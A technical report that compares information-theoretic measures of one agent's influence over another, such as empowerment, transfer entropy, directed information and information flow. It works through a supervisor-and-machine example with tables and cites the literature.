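Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring specificity as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. They showed that this quantity is undefined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) includes the choice of distribution in its own measure by requiring the user to specify an "intervention protocol". It equates an earlier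 notion of specificity with the case in which all interventions are equally likely.

The choice can change which cause looks more important. A cell can cut and rejoin, or splice, the instructions from a fruit fly gene called DSCAM in 38,016 ways, each producing a different protein. For the neurons in one fly's brain, Griffiths and colleagues calculated a specificity of 15.2 bits for splicing and 0 bits for DNA. The DNA scored 0 because they assumed that every neuron carries the same version of the gene. Like the contented supervisor's message, the DNA never varies here, though changing it would change the protein.

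Weber points out in a reply, *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, that the 15.2 bits do not quite describe actual variation either. Griffiths and colleagues had no data on how common each variant is, so they treated all 38,016 as equally likely. If a few variants dominate, the true figure is lower. Weber also argues that figures based on actual variation are hard to compare across contexts because they change so much with the abundance of each variant.

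Weber also objects to counting all physically possible variation, because this would include "mad" scenarios, such as an imaginary intervention that rewrites the genetic code after each step of protein assembly. Weber recommends counting only relevant potential variation. In biology, this means changes that natural processes could produce with a non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. Ordinary mutations meet both conditions, so DNA is a highly specific cause even where it does not currently vary.

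Transfer empowerment faces the same difficulty. The maximization covers every way of weighting the actions on A's list, but the analyst still has to choose which actions to list. The supervisor with the unreliable "stop" button could also cut the machine's power cable. If cutting the cable is certain to halt the machine, adding that action raises the capacity from 0.322 bits to 1 bit. This increase is about 60 times the gain from replacing uniform weights with capacity-achieving ones. Weber's standard of biological normality has no obvious counterpart for supervisors, so an analyst who reports a capacity should also report the list of actions used to calculate it.

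### The maximizing policy as a scoring device

The policy that achieves capacity need not resemble anything A would do. A supervisor who sent "stop" in 40% of steps would halt the machine a fifth of the time for no reason. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximizing policy "a device for scoring the state" and say that it does not model what the human will do. Their formula for empowerment contains no variable for the human's goals. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calls the maximizing policy a "probing policy" because its purpose is to test what the channel can carry.

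Even an agent designed to seek empowerment does not follow this policy. Salge and Polani explain that such an agent calculates the capacity of each state it could reach next and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest capacity. It might prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, since jumping is one more option, but it would not jump, because the fall could damage it or leave it with a long climb back. If its movements were unreliable, it would stay a little further from the edge.

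Often more than one policy maximizes influence. If A has two identical "stop" buttons, it reaches capacity by pressing them 40% of the time in total, however it divides the presses between them. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm keeps whatever proportion it started with, so its output doesn't predict which button A will press.

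## Longer horizons, feedback and what the source agent knows

Potential influence is a maximum over every policy available to A. When A sends a single message, a policy is a probability of sending "stop". Over several steps, the range of policies also depends on what A can see. A supervisor who watches the machine can fit each message to its current state, while one in another building may have to fix the whole day's messages in advance. Even if their panels and lines are identical, the supervisor who watches has more policies to choose from.

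### A button that reverses the machine

A's knowledge can matter even in a single step. Consider again the button that toggles the machine between running and halted, and suppose the machine is currently equally likely to be in either state. If 1 stands for a running machine or a button press, and 0 for a halted machine or no press, then B's next state is the exclusive-or of A's action and B's present state, B′ = A ⊕ B, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

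If supervisor A presses the button half of the time, an observer who knows machine B's present state again measures 1 bit of influence. But A cannot steer B at all without knowing that state, because B is equally likely to run or to halt next whether or not A presses the button. If A can see B's state, it can control B completely by pressing the button only when B is in the wrong state.

Capdepuy remarks that a single agent's empowerment does not require separating what the sender knows from what the receiver knows, because the agent is both. When A influences another agent, the difference is important:

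| Does A know B's present state? | Does the observer know it? | Most the observer can learn about A's choice (bits) | Can A steer B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 1 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |

If only A knows the machine's state, A's choice has to be defined as the state A wants the machine to be in, rather than as the press. If A wants each state half of the time, the wanted state shares a full bit of information with B's next state, while the presses share none, because A presses only when the machine is not already in the state A wants.

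*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) splits transfer entropy into a part that depends on the target's state and a part that does not. In one of its examples, adapted to the machine, a halted machine always follows A's latest signal. A running machine follows it with probability 1 − d and does the opposite with probability d. If A's signals are random, the transfer entropy is 1 bit both at d = 0, where the machine always follows the signal, and at d = 1, where it behaves like the machine with the reversing button. All of the transfer is state-independent at d = 0 and state-dependent at d = 1, where A can steer the machine only by watching it.

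They also applied the split to recordings of a sleep apnea patient's heart rate and breathing. The state-independent part was consistent with zero in both directions, so the transfer entropy between the two signals came from effects that depended on the target's state. Heart rate influenced breathing most when chest volume was low.

### Capacity with and without knowledge of the state

Capdepuy calls whatever an agent knows about the situation before it acts its context. Writing K for the context, Capdepuy puts four quantities in order:

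max over p(a) of I(A; B′) ≤ I*(A; B′|K) ≤ max over p(a) of I(A; B′|K) ≤ max over p(a|k) of I(A; B′|K).

The asterisk means that A keeps the action frequencies that maximize the leftmost quantity, while the observer learns K. Learning K cannot lower the quantity, because A's actions are independent of K and the observer only gains evidence. For the next quantity, A chooses the best frequencies for an observer who knows K. For the rightmost quantity, A also knows K and can use different frequencies in each situation.

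Capdepuy illustrates the effect of context with the line of three cells. The agent in that example moves itself, but the numbers are the same if A drives a cart, B, by remote control. A can tell the cart to go left, go right or stay, and the cart stays where it is if a wall blocks it. Suppose the cart is equally likely to be at either end. Each command then has two equally likely results. For example, "left" either leaves the cart at the left end or moves it from the right end to the middle. If A uses the three commands equally often, the cart is equally likely to end up in any cell, so the mutual information is log₂ 3 − 1, or 0.58 bits. If A knows which end the cart is at, it can choose between two cells with certainty, and the capacity is 1 bit.

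The table gives all four quantities for this case, and for a cart that is equally likely to be in any of the three cells:

| Who knows the cart's position | Cart at either end (bits) | Cart in any cell (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| The observer, with A's frequencies unchanged | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| The observer, with A's frequencies chosen again | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| The observer and A | 1.00 | 1.19 |

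The last two rows differ only in the right-hand column. In that column, an A that does not know the cart's position has to compromise between the middle cell, where all three commands are useful, and the end cells, where only two of them have different effects. On a line of two cells, knowing the position would make no difference, because "left" always brings the cart to the left cell and "right" always brings it to the right one.

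A can also gain knowledge by acting. As Capdepuy points out, an agent that has moved left twice on the line of three cells must be at the left end. Its capacity is then 1 bit, even if it has no sensor for its position. Memory helps for the same reason. In a simulation on a grid of 64 cells, Capdepuy gave an agent a sensor that detected only adjacent walls, and searched for a simple memory that summarized its past actions and sensor readings. A memory with six states raised the agent's capacity from 0.25 to 0.53 bits without changing its available moves.

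### Fixed sequences and policies that react

In open-loop use of a channel, A chooses a whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out whatever happens. Klyubin and colleagues defined n-step empowerment this way, as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the agent's final observation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* still uses open-loop sequences. They are convenient because each sequence can be treated as one large action. With two possible messages at each of three steps, there are eight sequences, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a table with eight rows.

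In closed-loop use, each action may depend on the states A has seen so far. With the same two messages and three steps, A then has 128 deterministic policies. This is the product of two choices for the first message, four rules for responding to the machine's next state, and sixteen rules for responding to the two states after the first message.

Suppose a power surge makes it random whether the machine with the reversing button is running or halted after the first step. A supervisor who decided on both actions in advance cannot affect which state the machine is in after the second step, but one who looks at it after the surge can set that state at will.

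The result also depends on which of B's states count as the output. Capdepuy distinguishes channels whose output is B's states after the last action from channels whose output also includes the states in between. On the original noisy line, the machine follows only its latest message. Over ten steps, the capacity from all of A's messages to the final state is therefore still 0.531 bits, but the capacity to the whole sequence of states is 5.31 bits. Feedback would not raise either figure, because this channel has no memory. Feedback can raise capacity only when the effect of A's action depends on what happened earlier.

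### Why closed-loop capacity needs directed information

Once A can react to B, mutual information no longer measures only A's influence. The supervisor on the cut line who repeated each of the machine's states one step later shared 999 bits with the machine over 1,000 steps without affecting it. Repeating the machine's states is a closed-loop policy, so maximizing mutual information over all such policies would give the supervisor at least 999 bits of potential influence through a line that carries nothing, whereas directed information gives 0.

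The closed-loop capacity over T steps is therefore the largest directed information that any history-dependent policy can produce. If Bₜ is the state that follows action Aₜ, and b₀ is the state at the start, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it as

C = max Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Bₜ | b₀, B₁…Bₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T.

The maximum is over all choices of the distributions p(aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁, b₀…bₜ₋₁), one for each step. A's action can therefore depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on anything later. Tsur and colleagues note that this is a convex optimization problem when there are finitely many actions and states, so a search that can no longer improve its result by small changes has found the true maximum.

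This capacity is never below the open-loop capacity because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, the policies in the maximization include fixed action sequences, for which directed information equals mutual information. It is also never below the capacity to the final state alone, since the final state is part of the state sequence. It cannot exceed T log₂ m bits, where m is the number of actions A can choose from at each step.

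But the formula still conditions on B's past, which the observer knows and A may not. After the power surge, a supervisor who presses the reversing button at random without looking at the machine generates 1 bit of directed information in the second step. Closed-loop capacity therefore measures how much A's actions can affect B's states. If A cannot see B, this can be more than A can deliberately bring about.

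### Process Empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, moved away from open-loop empowerment, which assumes that an agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, because it underestimates the influence of agents that have to correct for disturbances. In their example, a robot crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind can step back towards the middle after each gust if it watches where it is, but a blindfolded robot that follows a fixed sequence of steps will probably fall off.

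Their replacement, process empowerment, is the largest mutual information between the final state and everything before it, over all policies that react to what the agent observes:

max I(B_T; A₁…A_T, B₁…B_T₋₁ | b₀).

The paper uses the agent's own sensor readings as the states, and this report uses B instead. Tiomkin and colleagues extended the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute this maximum by updating the rule for each step in turn.

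They tested it first on a grid with a narrow strip on the left, a bridge three cells long, and a large open area on the right. At each step, wind pushed the agent to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.3, and falling into the water ended its control for good. Open-loop empowerment dipped in the middle of the bridge, so an agent that always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest value would have stayed on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. The two measures were equal without wind, and the gap between them grew with wind strength.

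In another test, a simple controller pushed the agent along a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. At some steps, the agent moved towards higher empowerment instead of following the controller. Without noise, either open-loop or process empowerment guided it around the obstacle, but only process empowerment did so when each step had a 20% chance of a random disturbance. In a third test, on a circular racetrack, the controller sometimes steered the agent off the course. At a noise level of 25%, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment still kept the agent under control across most of the track.

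All of these agents controlled their own movements. Tiomkin and colleagues expect reactive policies to matter even more when agents interact, because fixed sequences ignore how the agents respond to each other, but they left this for later work.

As a measure of influence over another agent, process empowerment has the drawback that it includes the intermediate states as well as the actions. Suppose a machine ignores A, settles at random into running or halting after the first step, and then stays that way. Its state after the first step determines its state after the second, so the two-step process empowerment is 1 bit, even though A has no influence and the directed information from A is 0. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge the drawback and say that leaving out the intermediate states would isolate the effect of the actions, but they do not have an equally convenient algorithm for that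 version.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) had earlier taken a different approach in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, treating the agent's choice of a whole policy as the channel's input and the agent's final state as its output. Policies that lead to the same state then count as one option, and random changes in the surroundings add nothing by themselves. This also handles the reversing button correctly. A supervisor who can see the machine has two useful policies, "make it run" and "make it halt", and scores 1 bit, while one who cannot see it scores 0.

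Gregor and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where the safe moves alternated from cell to cell like the colours of a chessboard, and a wrong move trapped the agent for a long time. Safe moves sometimes failed, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. They calculated open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions, and in the dangerous area it fell as the sequences became longer. Agents that could react learned to reach many different places there.

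### Bits per step and bits per window

Transfer entropy is a rate in bits per step, whereas the closed-loop capacity above is a total over T steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this capacity in a chain of inequalities about a person's power. They keep it as a total so that they can compare it with the number of bits needed to identify the person's goal.

Mixing per-step values with ten-step totals can understate or overstate influence. A supervisor who sends "stop" over the noisy line in 10% of steps has a transfer entropy of 0.211 bits per step, or 2.11 bits over ten steps. The capacity over ten steps is 5.31 bits, so the supervisor uses about 40% of it. Comparing the per-step 0.211 bits with the ten-step capacity would give only 4%. Comparing the ten-step total of 2.11 bits with the one-step capacity of 0.531 bits would give about four times the maximum possible influence.

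Converting a total into a rate is safe here because every step is alike. For the supervisor who tosses a coin only once each morning, the total over a long day is about 1 bit however long the day is, so doubling the day's length halves the average per step. Comparing totals over the same window is therefore safer.

The time windows for A's actions and B's states can differ. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) extends Capdepuy's closed-loop definition using a more general form of directed information that allows separate windows. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) restates the resulting capacity as a maximum over the agents in a given class. Separate windows help when effects are delayed. If a message takes an hour to reach the machine, a calculation that covers only the next ten minutes of both agents' behaviour will give 0.

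### Influence that A must first move to obtain

A capacity over a short horizon also leaves out influence that A could gain by going somewhere else first. Suppose the supervisor is two steps away from the control panel, and the line carries "continue" whenever nobody is at the panel. Nothing the supervisor does affects the machine until they arrive. From the third step on, each message can add 0.531 bits.

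| Steps in the window | Capacity from the panel (bits) | Capacity from two steps away (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 4.25 |

If the capacity is calculated for only one step, the absent supervisor appears to have no potential influence, even though a short walk would provide it. Capdepuy describes how an agent with a model of its surroundings can use dynamic programming, a method for planning several steps ahead, to find a route to states with high capacity, such as the middle of the three-cell line.

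A longer horizon reveals this kind of influence only if the calculation also allows A to react. On the windy bridge, most fixed sequences ended in the water before they reached the open area, so extending the horizon alone would have helped little.

A long window can also hide a delay. Over ten steps, the absent supervisor has 80% of the capacity of one at the panel, but has none in an emergency that leaves only two steps to act.

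## When realized influence can exceed potential influence

A supervisor who sends "stop" over the noisy line in 10% of steps has a transfer entropy of 0.211 bits, well below the capacity of 0.531 bits. However, transfer entropy can exceed capacity when the two are calculated for different channels. For example, transfer entropy can be 1 bit where capacity is 0.

### Why capacity is normally the upper limit

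In any situation r, A's current policy gives each action a certain probability, and some amount of information I(A; B′|r) passes to B's next state as a result. Transfer empowerment E(r) is the largest amount that any probabilities could produce, so it is at least as high. Averaging over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs, gives

Σ p(r) I(A; B′|r) ≤ Σ p(r) E(r).

If r is B's past and only A's latest action affects B′, the left side is the transfer entropy. The right side is the capacity averaged over the states the agents visit.

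A's capacity in some situations can be far higher than this average. Suppose a fire alarm sounds in 1% of steps and unlocks a panel from which A can put the machine into any of eight emergency modes without error. A's capacity during an alarm is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but the alarms add only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 bits to the average, which comes to 0.99 × 0.531 + 0.03 = 0.556 bits. If A chose a mode at random during each alarm, A's realized influence in those steps would be 3 bits, more than five times the average capacity. The inequality still holds, because it applies to two averages or to two values in the same situation, not to a value in one situation and an average over all of them.

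The weights p(r) also depend on A's current policy. A supervisor who spends 90% of the time away from the control panel has an average capacity of 0.053 bits. If the same supervisor then stays at the panel and chooses each message by tossing a coin, the transfer entropy rises to 0.531 bits, ten times that average capacity. The average capacity is therefore an upper limit on transfer entropy only under the policy that produced the weights.

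### What the two figures must share

Realized influence can exceed potential influence if the maximization leaves out the policy that A follows. For example, if the analyst omits cutting the power from the list of actions, a supervisor who often does so can have more realized influence than the capacity calculated for the unreliable "stop" button.

The same problem can arise if an analyst weights all actions equally instead of finding the weights that maximize mutual information. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. The mutual information is about 0.08 bits if all 100 are equally likely, but the capacity is 1 bit. An agent that used the one different action in 10% of steps would have a realized influence of 0.469 bits, nearly six times the equal-weight estimate.

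Both calculations must also use the same horizon. If the noisy line delays every message by one step, A's latest message has no effect on B's next state, so the one-step capacity is 0. But transfer entropy covers all of A's past messages, so it is still 0.531 bits for a coin-tossing supervisor.

Finally, both calculations must assume the same knowledge of the situation. In the example of the button that reverses the machine, an observer who knows the machine's state measures 1 bit of influence, while a capacity calculated without that knowledge is 0 bits. Ji and colleagues avoid this mismatch by defining potential and effective empowerment at the same starting state.

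Even when all of this is in order, an estimate from a log can exceed the capacity by chance. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (Kirkley, 2025) points out that estimates of transfer entropy are rarely 0, even for completely unrelated records. Suppose A and a disconnected machine both act at random for 1,000 steps, and an analyst uses the previous three steps of each record to predict the machine's next step. The estimate will average about 0.04 bits, although the true transfer entropy and the capacity are both 0. Kirkley's corrected version reduces this error by accounting for the information needed to specify how often each combination of values occurs in the log.

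### A hidden coin

A common cause can produce a much larger excess, and a longer log does not remove it. Suppose A's line to the machine is cut, and a scheduler tosses a coin at each step. On heads, the scheduler tells A to send "continue" and runs the machine in the next step. On tails, it tells A to send "stop" and halts the machine. A always obeys.

| A sends | Chance that B runs next, according to the log | Chance that B runs next if someone else sets A's message |
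|---|---|---|
| "continue" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "stop" | 0 | 0.5 |

B's past does not help predict the next toss, so an observer who has watched only B has 1 bit of uncertainty about B's next state. A's message removes all of this uncertainty, so the transfer entropy and the directed information per step are both 1 bit. But A has no effect on the machine. If someone replaced A's messages with their own, the machine would still run half the time after either message, so the capacity is 0.

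Maximizing alone does not prevent the error, because running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the middle column would also give 1 bit. Capacity is correct here only if it is calculated from a table that describes what happens when someone sets A's action, as Salge and colleagues require.

The common cause can also be a physical condition, such as the machine's temperature. Suppose the machine shuts itself down when it overheats, and a supervisor with a temperature gauge always sends "stop" just before this happens. The messages predict the shutdowns, so transfer entropy is positive even if the line is cut.

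*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026), a tutorial, warns that a hidden common driver can make many standard methods report influence where there is no mechanism for it. These methods assume the data include every common cause. Some newer methods drop this assumption and can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden cause, but they cannot recover the hidden process.

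If the analyst finds a record of the coin tosses, conditioning on it lowers the transfer entropy to 0, which is correct. But the result would also be 0 if the line were intact and the machine responded only to A, because the coin already reveals what A will send. The results differ only if A's message sometimes departs from the coin. If A sends the opposite message in 10% of steps, the conditional transfer entropy stays at 0 for the disconnected machine and rises to h(0.1) = 0.469 bits for the machine that responds to A.

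### Information flow

A measure of realized influence can avoid the problem if it uses the same kind of table as capacity. Ay and Polani (2006) proposed one, called information flow, in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. They compare measuring it to tracing a river with a dye that does not occur there naturally. An experimenter could likewise add random variation to A's actions and look for it in B's states. But information does not add up as water does, so a small disturbance does not show how much information flows in the undisturbed system.

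Ay and Polani therefore define the flow through a calculation. Let p(b|â) be the probability that B's next state is b when someone sets A's action to a. Then

I(A→B) = Σ p(a) p(b|â) log₂[p(b|â)/q(b)], where q(b) = Σ p(a) p(b|â).

This is the usual mutual information, except that p(b|â) replaces the frequencies in the logarithm. It keeps A's own action frequencies, p(a). In the hidden coin example, p(b|â) and q(b) are both 0.5 for every message and state, so every logarithm is 0 and the flow is also 0.

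Information flow cannot exceed the capacity of the same channel, because capacity is the maximum over all the frequencies with which A could choose its actions, including the frequencies A actually uses. Information flow still measures realized influence, so it is 0 for the contented supervisor who never sends "stop".

Finding p(b|â) usually takes an experiment or knowledge of the mechanism. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, describe a case in which a log is enough. If U accounts for every common cause of A and B, and A's action does not affect U, then

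p(b|â) = Σ p(b|a, u) p(u).

The log must contain every relevant combination of a and u. The formula therefore works for a supervisor who sometimes goes against a recorded coin flip, but not for one who always follows it.

Ay and Polani also let the analyst impose other variables, or set them by intervention, while measuring A's effect. In an adaptation of one of their examples, A and another supervisor follow the same coin flip, so they always send the same message. One machine always copies A's message. A second machine copies it only when the supervisors agree, and otherwise runs or halts at random. The two machines' logs look the same because the supervisors never disagree. But if the analyst imposes the other supervisor's message, A's information flow is 1 bit to the first machine and 0.311 bits to the second.

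Imposing a variable can also raise the flow. Suppose a machine halts only if exactly one of two assistants presses a button, and A gives both assistants the same random instruction. The machine never halts, so the information flow from A to the machine is 0. If the analyst imposes one assistant's action, A's instruction to the other determines whether the machine halts, and the flow is 1 bit. A flow can therefore exceed a capacity if the analyst imposes a variable in one calculation but not in the other.

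Janzing and colleagues object that information flow can vanish when the analyst imposes a variable that determines A's action. If A follows a schedule exactly, A's messages cannot vary once the analyst imposes the schedule, so the flow is 0 even if the machine obeys every message. They propose instead to cut the connection and send the machine random messages in the same proportions as A's usual ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the machine's actual behaviour and its behaviour after the cut. They compare this to judging a vaccine by giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random, rather than to the people who asked for them.

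This measure can exceed the average capacity even without a hidden cause. Suppose a machine takes orders only when it is overheated, which is true in 10% of steps, and A sends "stop" in exactly those steps. After the cut, an overheated machine would receive "stop" only 10% of the time. The divergence is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits in each overheated step, or 0.332 bits averaged over all steps. The average capacity is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits. The two differ because the divergence measures how much the machine's behaviour depends on the timing of A's messages, while capacity measures how much A's choices can vary that behaviour once the temperature is known.

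### Prediction and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko argue that both measures are useful, transfer entropy for questions about prediction and information flow for questions about causal effect.

They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each either 0 or 1. Each cell updates its value from its own last value and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they used, most of the row settles into a repeating pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. For the effect of a cell on its right-hand neighbour, they found these averages:

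| Measure | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given 16 past states of the target | 0.080 |
| The same, also given the target's other neighbour | 0.193 |
| The same, but given only one past state of the target | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

In the repeating regions, transfer entropy was close to 0, because each cell's long history was enough to predict its next value. But the pattern lasts four steps, longer than any cell could produce alone, so the cells must be acting on each other. Information flow was about as high there as in the gliders, the only place where transfer entropy was high.

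Lizier and Prokopenko also calculated transfer entropy between cells two places apart over a single step. The automaton's rule is fully known and lets a cell affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so the capacity at this distance is 0. The transfer entropy was nevertheless positive, and its pattern resembled the one for neighbouring cells. As with the hidden coin, the error came from a correlation, here between the more distant cell and a cell that did have an effect. When the calculation also accounted for the cells in between, the result fell to 0.

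They recommend using information flow first, to establish which sources affect the target, and then transfer entropy only for those sources. If intervention is impossible, the next best choice is transfer entropy conditioned on every other direct cause and on only as much of the target's past as affects it. In the automaton, this version came within 0.002 bits of the information flow. It can still miss a cause if the log lacks a crucial combination of conditions. For example, a short circuit may start a fire only near flammable material. If the log never includes a short circuit near flammable material without some other possible trigger, the calculation cannot reveal the link.

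In *Information Flows?*, James and colleagues also object to how transfer entropy handles more than one source. Suppose a machine runs only if exactly one of two supervisors presses a button, and each supervisor tosses a coin to decide. The transfer entropy from either supervisor is 0, although together they determine the machine's state. Conditioned on the other supervisor's choice, the transfer entropy from each is 1 bit. These add up to 2 bits, but the machine's state has only 1 bit of entropy.

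*Modes of Information Flow* (James and colleagues, 2018) explains that conditioning on a variable removes the information it shares with the source, but adds information that appears only when both are known. The paper calls the added part synergistic flow and separates it from intrinsic flow, which comes from the source alone. Transfer entropy combines the two flows.

James and colleagues suspect that Ay and Polani's measure has the same flaw. It does behave the same way in this example, giving 0 bits if the analyst leaves the other supervisor's press alone and 1 bit if the analyst imposes it. The inequality still holds, because each supervisor's capacity is also 0 bits if the other's press is unknown and 1 bit if it is known.

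### When transfer entropy vanishes but the effect does not

Transfer entropy can be too high because of a common cause, or far too low because of predictability. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) shows this with two coupled processes with adjustable noise. In the machine example, suppose A tries to alternate between "continue" and "stop" but sometimes repeats a message by mistake, and the line garbles messages as often as A makes mistakes.

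| Rate of mistakes and of garbled messages | Transfer entropy, given B's last state (bits) | Causal flow from A to B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.116 | 0.119 |
| 20% | 0.244 | 0.278 |
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.531 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 1% | 0.111 | 0.919 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

As errors become rarer, the causal flow rises steadily, while transfer entropy rises at first and then falls back to 0. Its value is 0 for the strictly alternating supervisor on a perfect line.

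Ay attributes this to what he calls a ghost channel. Calculating transfer entropy requires the probability of B's next state given its last one. The machine has no memory, so no channel runs from B's past to its future, but A's regular behavior makes this probability look like one.

Ay's solution is to group two of B's past states together if the machine would respond to every message in the same way after either one. For a machine without memory, all past states fall into one group, and the measure becomes the ordinary mutual information between A's message and B's next state. Calculating the measure requires knowing how the machine responds to every combination of inputs, including those that never appear in the log, but it doesn't require an experiment.

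Information flow can also differ between systems with identical logs, such as a machine that follows an alternating supervisor and one that runs on its own timer. Ay and Polani calculated a flow of 1 bit between two processes that copy each other at every step, and 0 bits between two that each reverse their own last state.

### From attaining goals to capacity

When both figures refer to the same channel, the inequality between realized and potential influence can form part of a longer chain. The main result of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, their Theorem 4.1, connects it to a person's ability to attain goals:

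floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ capacity.

In the model, a human and a robot interact for a fixed number of steps. The human pursues one of N possible goals, unknown to the robot. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the human's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from the states. Capacity is the closed-loop maximum of the directed information from the human's actions to the states.

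Suppose A, the supervisor, wants the machine to be either running or halted after ten steps, with equal probability, and sends the matching message at every step. On the noisy line, A attains the goal 90% of the time, so an observer who guesses that A wanted the machine's final state is right 90% of the time. By Fano's inequality, if there are N possible goals and the observer's error rate is x, the observer's remaining uncertainty is at most h(x) + x log₂(N − 1) bits. Here that is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The observer began with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the states must provide at least 0.531 bits of information about the goal. They provide 0.997 bits, because the observer can use all ten states rather than just the last.

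In general, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate this floor from a measure they call individual power, and the floor rises as individual power does. To calculate individual power, they take the probability that the human would attain each goal if they pursued it, raise each probability to an exponent ζ of at least 1, add the results and take the logarithm. With ζ = 1, the supervisor's individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.848. The calculation of the floor assumes that all N goals are equally likely and that no sequence of states satisfies two of them.

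Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information because the goal affects the states only through the human's actions. The usual proof assumes a one-way chain from goals to actions to states, so it does not apply when the human can react to the states. For example, suppose a disconnected machine runs or halts at random, and A then records whether the result matched the goal. The machine's state alone reveals nothing about the goal, but someone who also sees A's record can infer the goal from the state. To cover such cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an argument that Massey developed for channels with feedback, treating the goal as the message.

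The last inequality holds because the human's behaviour, averaged over goals, is one of the policies in the maximization. This averaged policy can depend on past actions even if the policy for each goal does not, because past actions are evidence of which goal the human is pursuing. The maximization therefore has to include policies that depend on past actions.

### Unused capacity and influence unrelated to the goal

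The theorem's proof also splits the gap between capacity and goal revelation into two parts:

capacity − revelation = (capacity − directed information) + directed information given the goal.

The first part is capacity that the human does not use. The second is influence unrelated to the goal, such as the effects of random experiments or of habitually pressing buttons while waiting.

Unlike the steady supervisor, a restless one tosses a coin to choose each of the first nine messages and matches the message to the goal only at the tenth step. The machine follows only the latest message, so both supervisors attain their goals 90% of the time.

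| Over ten steps (bits) | Steady supervisor | Restless supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from goal attainment | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Goal revelation | 0.997 | 0.531 |
| Directed information | 0.997 | 5.31 |
| Capacity | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Unused capacity | 4.31 | 0 |
| Influence unrelated to the goal | 0 | 4.78 |

The restless supervisor has more than five times the realized influence of the steady one, but is no better at getting what they want.

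The steady supervisor's policy is deterministic, so the goal and the states so far determine every action. Given those states, the actions can vary only with the goal, so all of the directed information is goal revelation. With N possible goals, it can never exceed log₂ N bits, however many steps the interaction lasts. For 1,000 goals, the limit is 9.97 bits. If a hundred goals lead to only two different behaviours, the limit is 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expect rational agents to tend towards deterministic policies, so they treat a large unused capacity as normal rather than as a fault in the person's behaviour.

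If A always wants the machine to run, there is no uncertainty about the goal, so goal revelation and directed information are both 0, no matter how reliably A succeeds. The floor does not apply because it assumes that every candidate goal is equally likely. A high capacity also does not guarantee that A can attain any goal, and the same paper constructs cases with large capacity in which A can attain none.

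### Applying the theorem to another agent

The theorem concerns a human's influence on the states that the human and the robot share, not influence over the robot. These states can include things that have nothing to do with the robot, such as where the human is standing. In the supervisor example, the only shared state is the machine's, so influence on the shared state is influence over the machine. To measure influence over B in general, one has to calculate every quantity in the chain using only B's states or actions, and the goals have to concern what B does.

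B must also have no way of learning A's goal except through A's actions. In the original model, the robot's policy depends only on the current state. Suppose instead that a scheduler tells both A and B what A's goal is, and B carries it out. B's states reveal the goal completely, even if the line between A and B is cut so that the capacity is 0. The goal plays the same role here as the hidden coin.

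Leaving out part of the shared state can create a common cause as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone sees the whole state. Suppose an analyst keeps the record of when the machine ran but leaves out its temperature. A supervisor who watches the temperature gauge is then responding to something that also affects the machine but is missing from the calculation. The analyst can avoid this by including the temperature in the state or by considering only policies that do not use it. Similarly, if B remembers earlier messages, the state has to include B's memory, or the calculation has to allow B's response to depend on the whole history of A's actions.

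## How the target's response and other agents change the measure

The capacity from A to B is defined for fixed policies of B and any other agents. If B changes how it responds, or a second supervisor starts sending messages to the same machine, A's potential influence can rise or fall even though A's options stay the same.

### Obedience and defiance

Suppose the line is perfect and B obeys each message with probability q. Otherwise B picks one of its two states at random, and half of these picks match the message. B therefore does the opposite of what A says with probability (1 − q)/2, and the capacity is 1 − h((1 − q)/2).

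| How B responds | Chance that B does what A says | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys (q = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys with probability 0.8, otherwise random | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| Obeys with probability 0.5, otherwise random | 0.75 | 0.189 |
| Always random (q = 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
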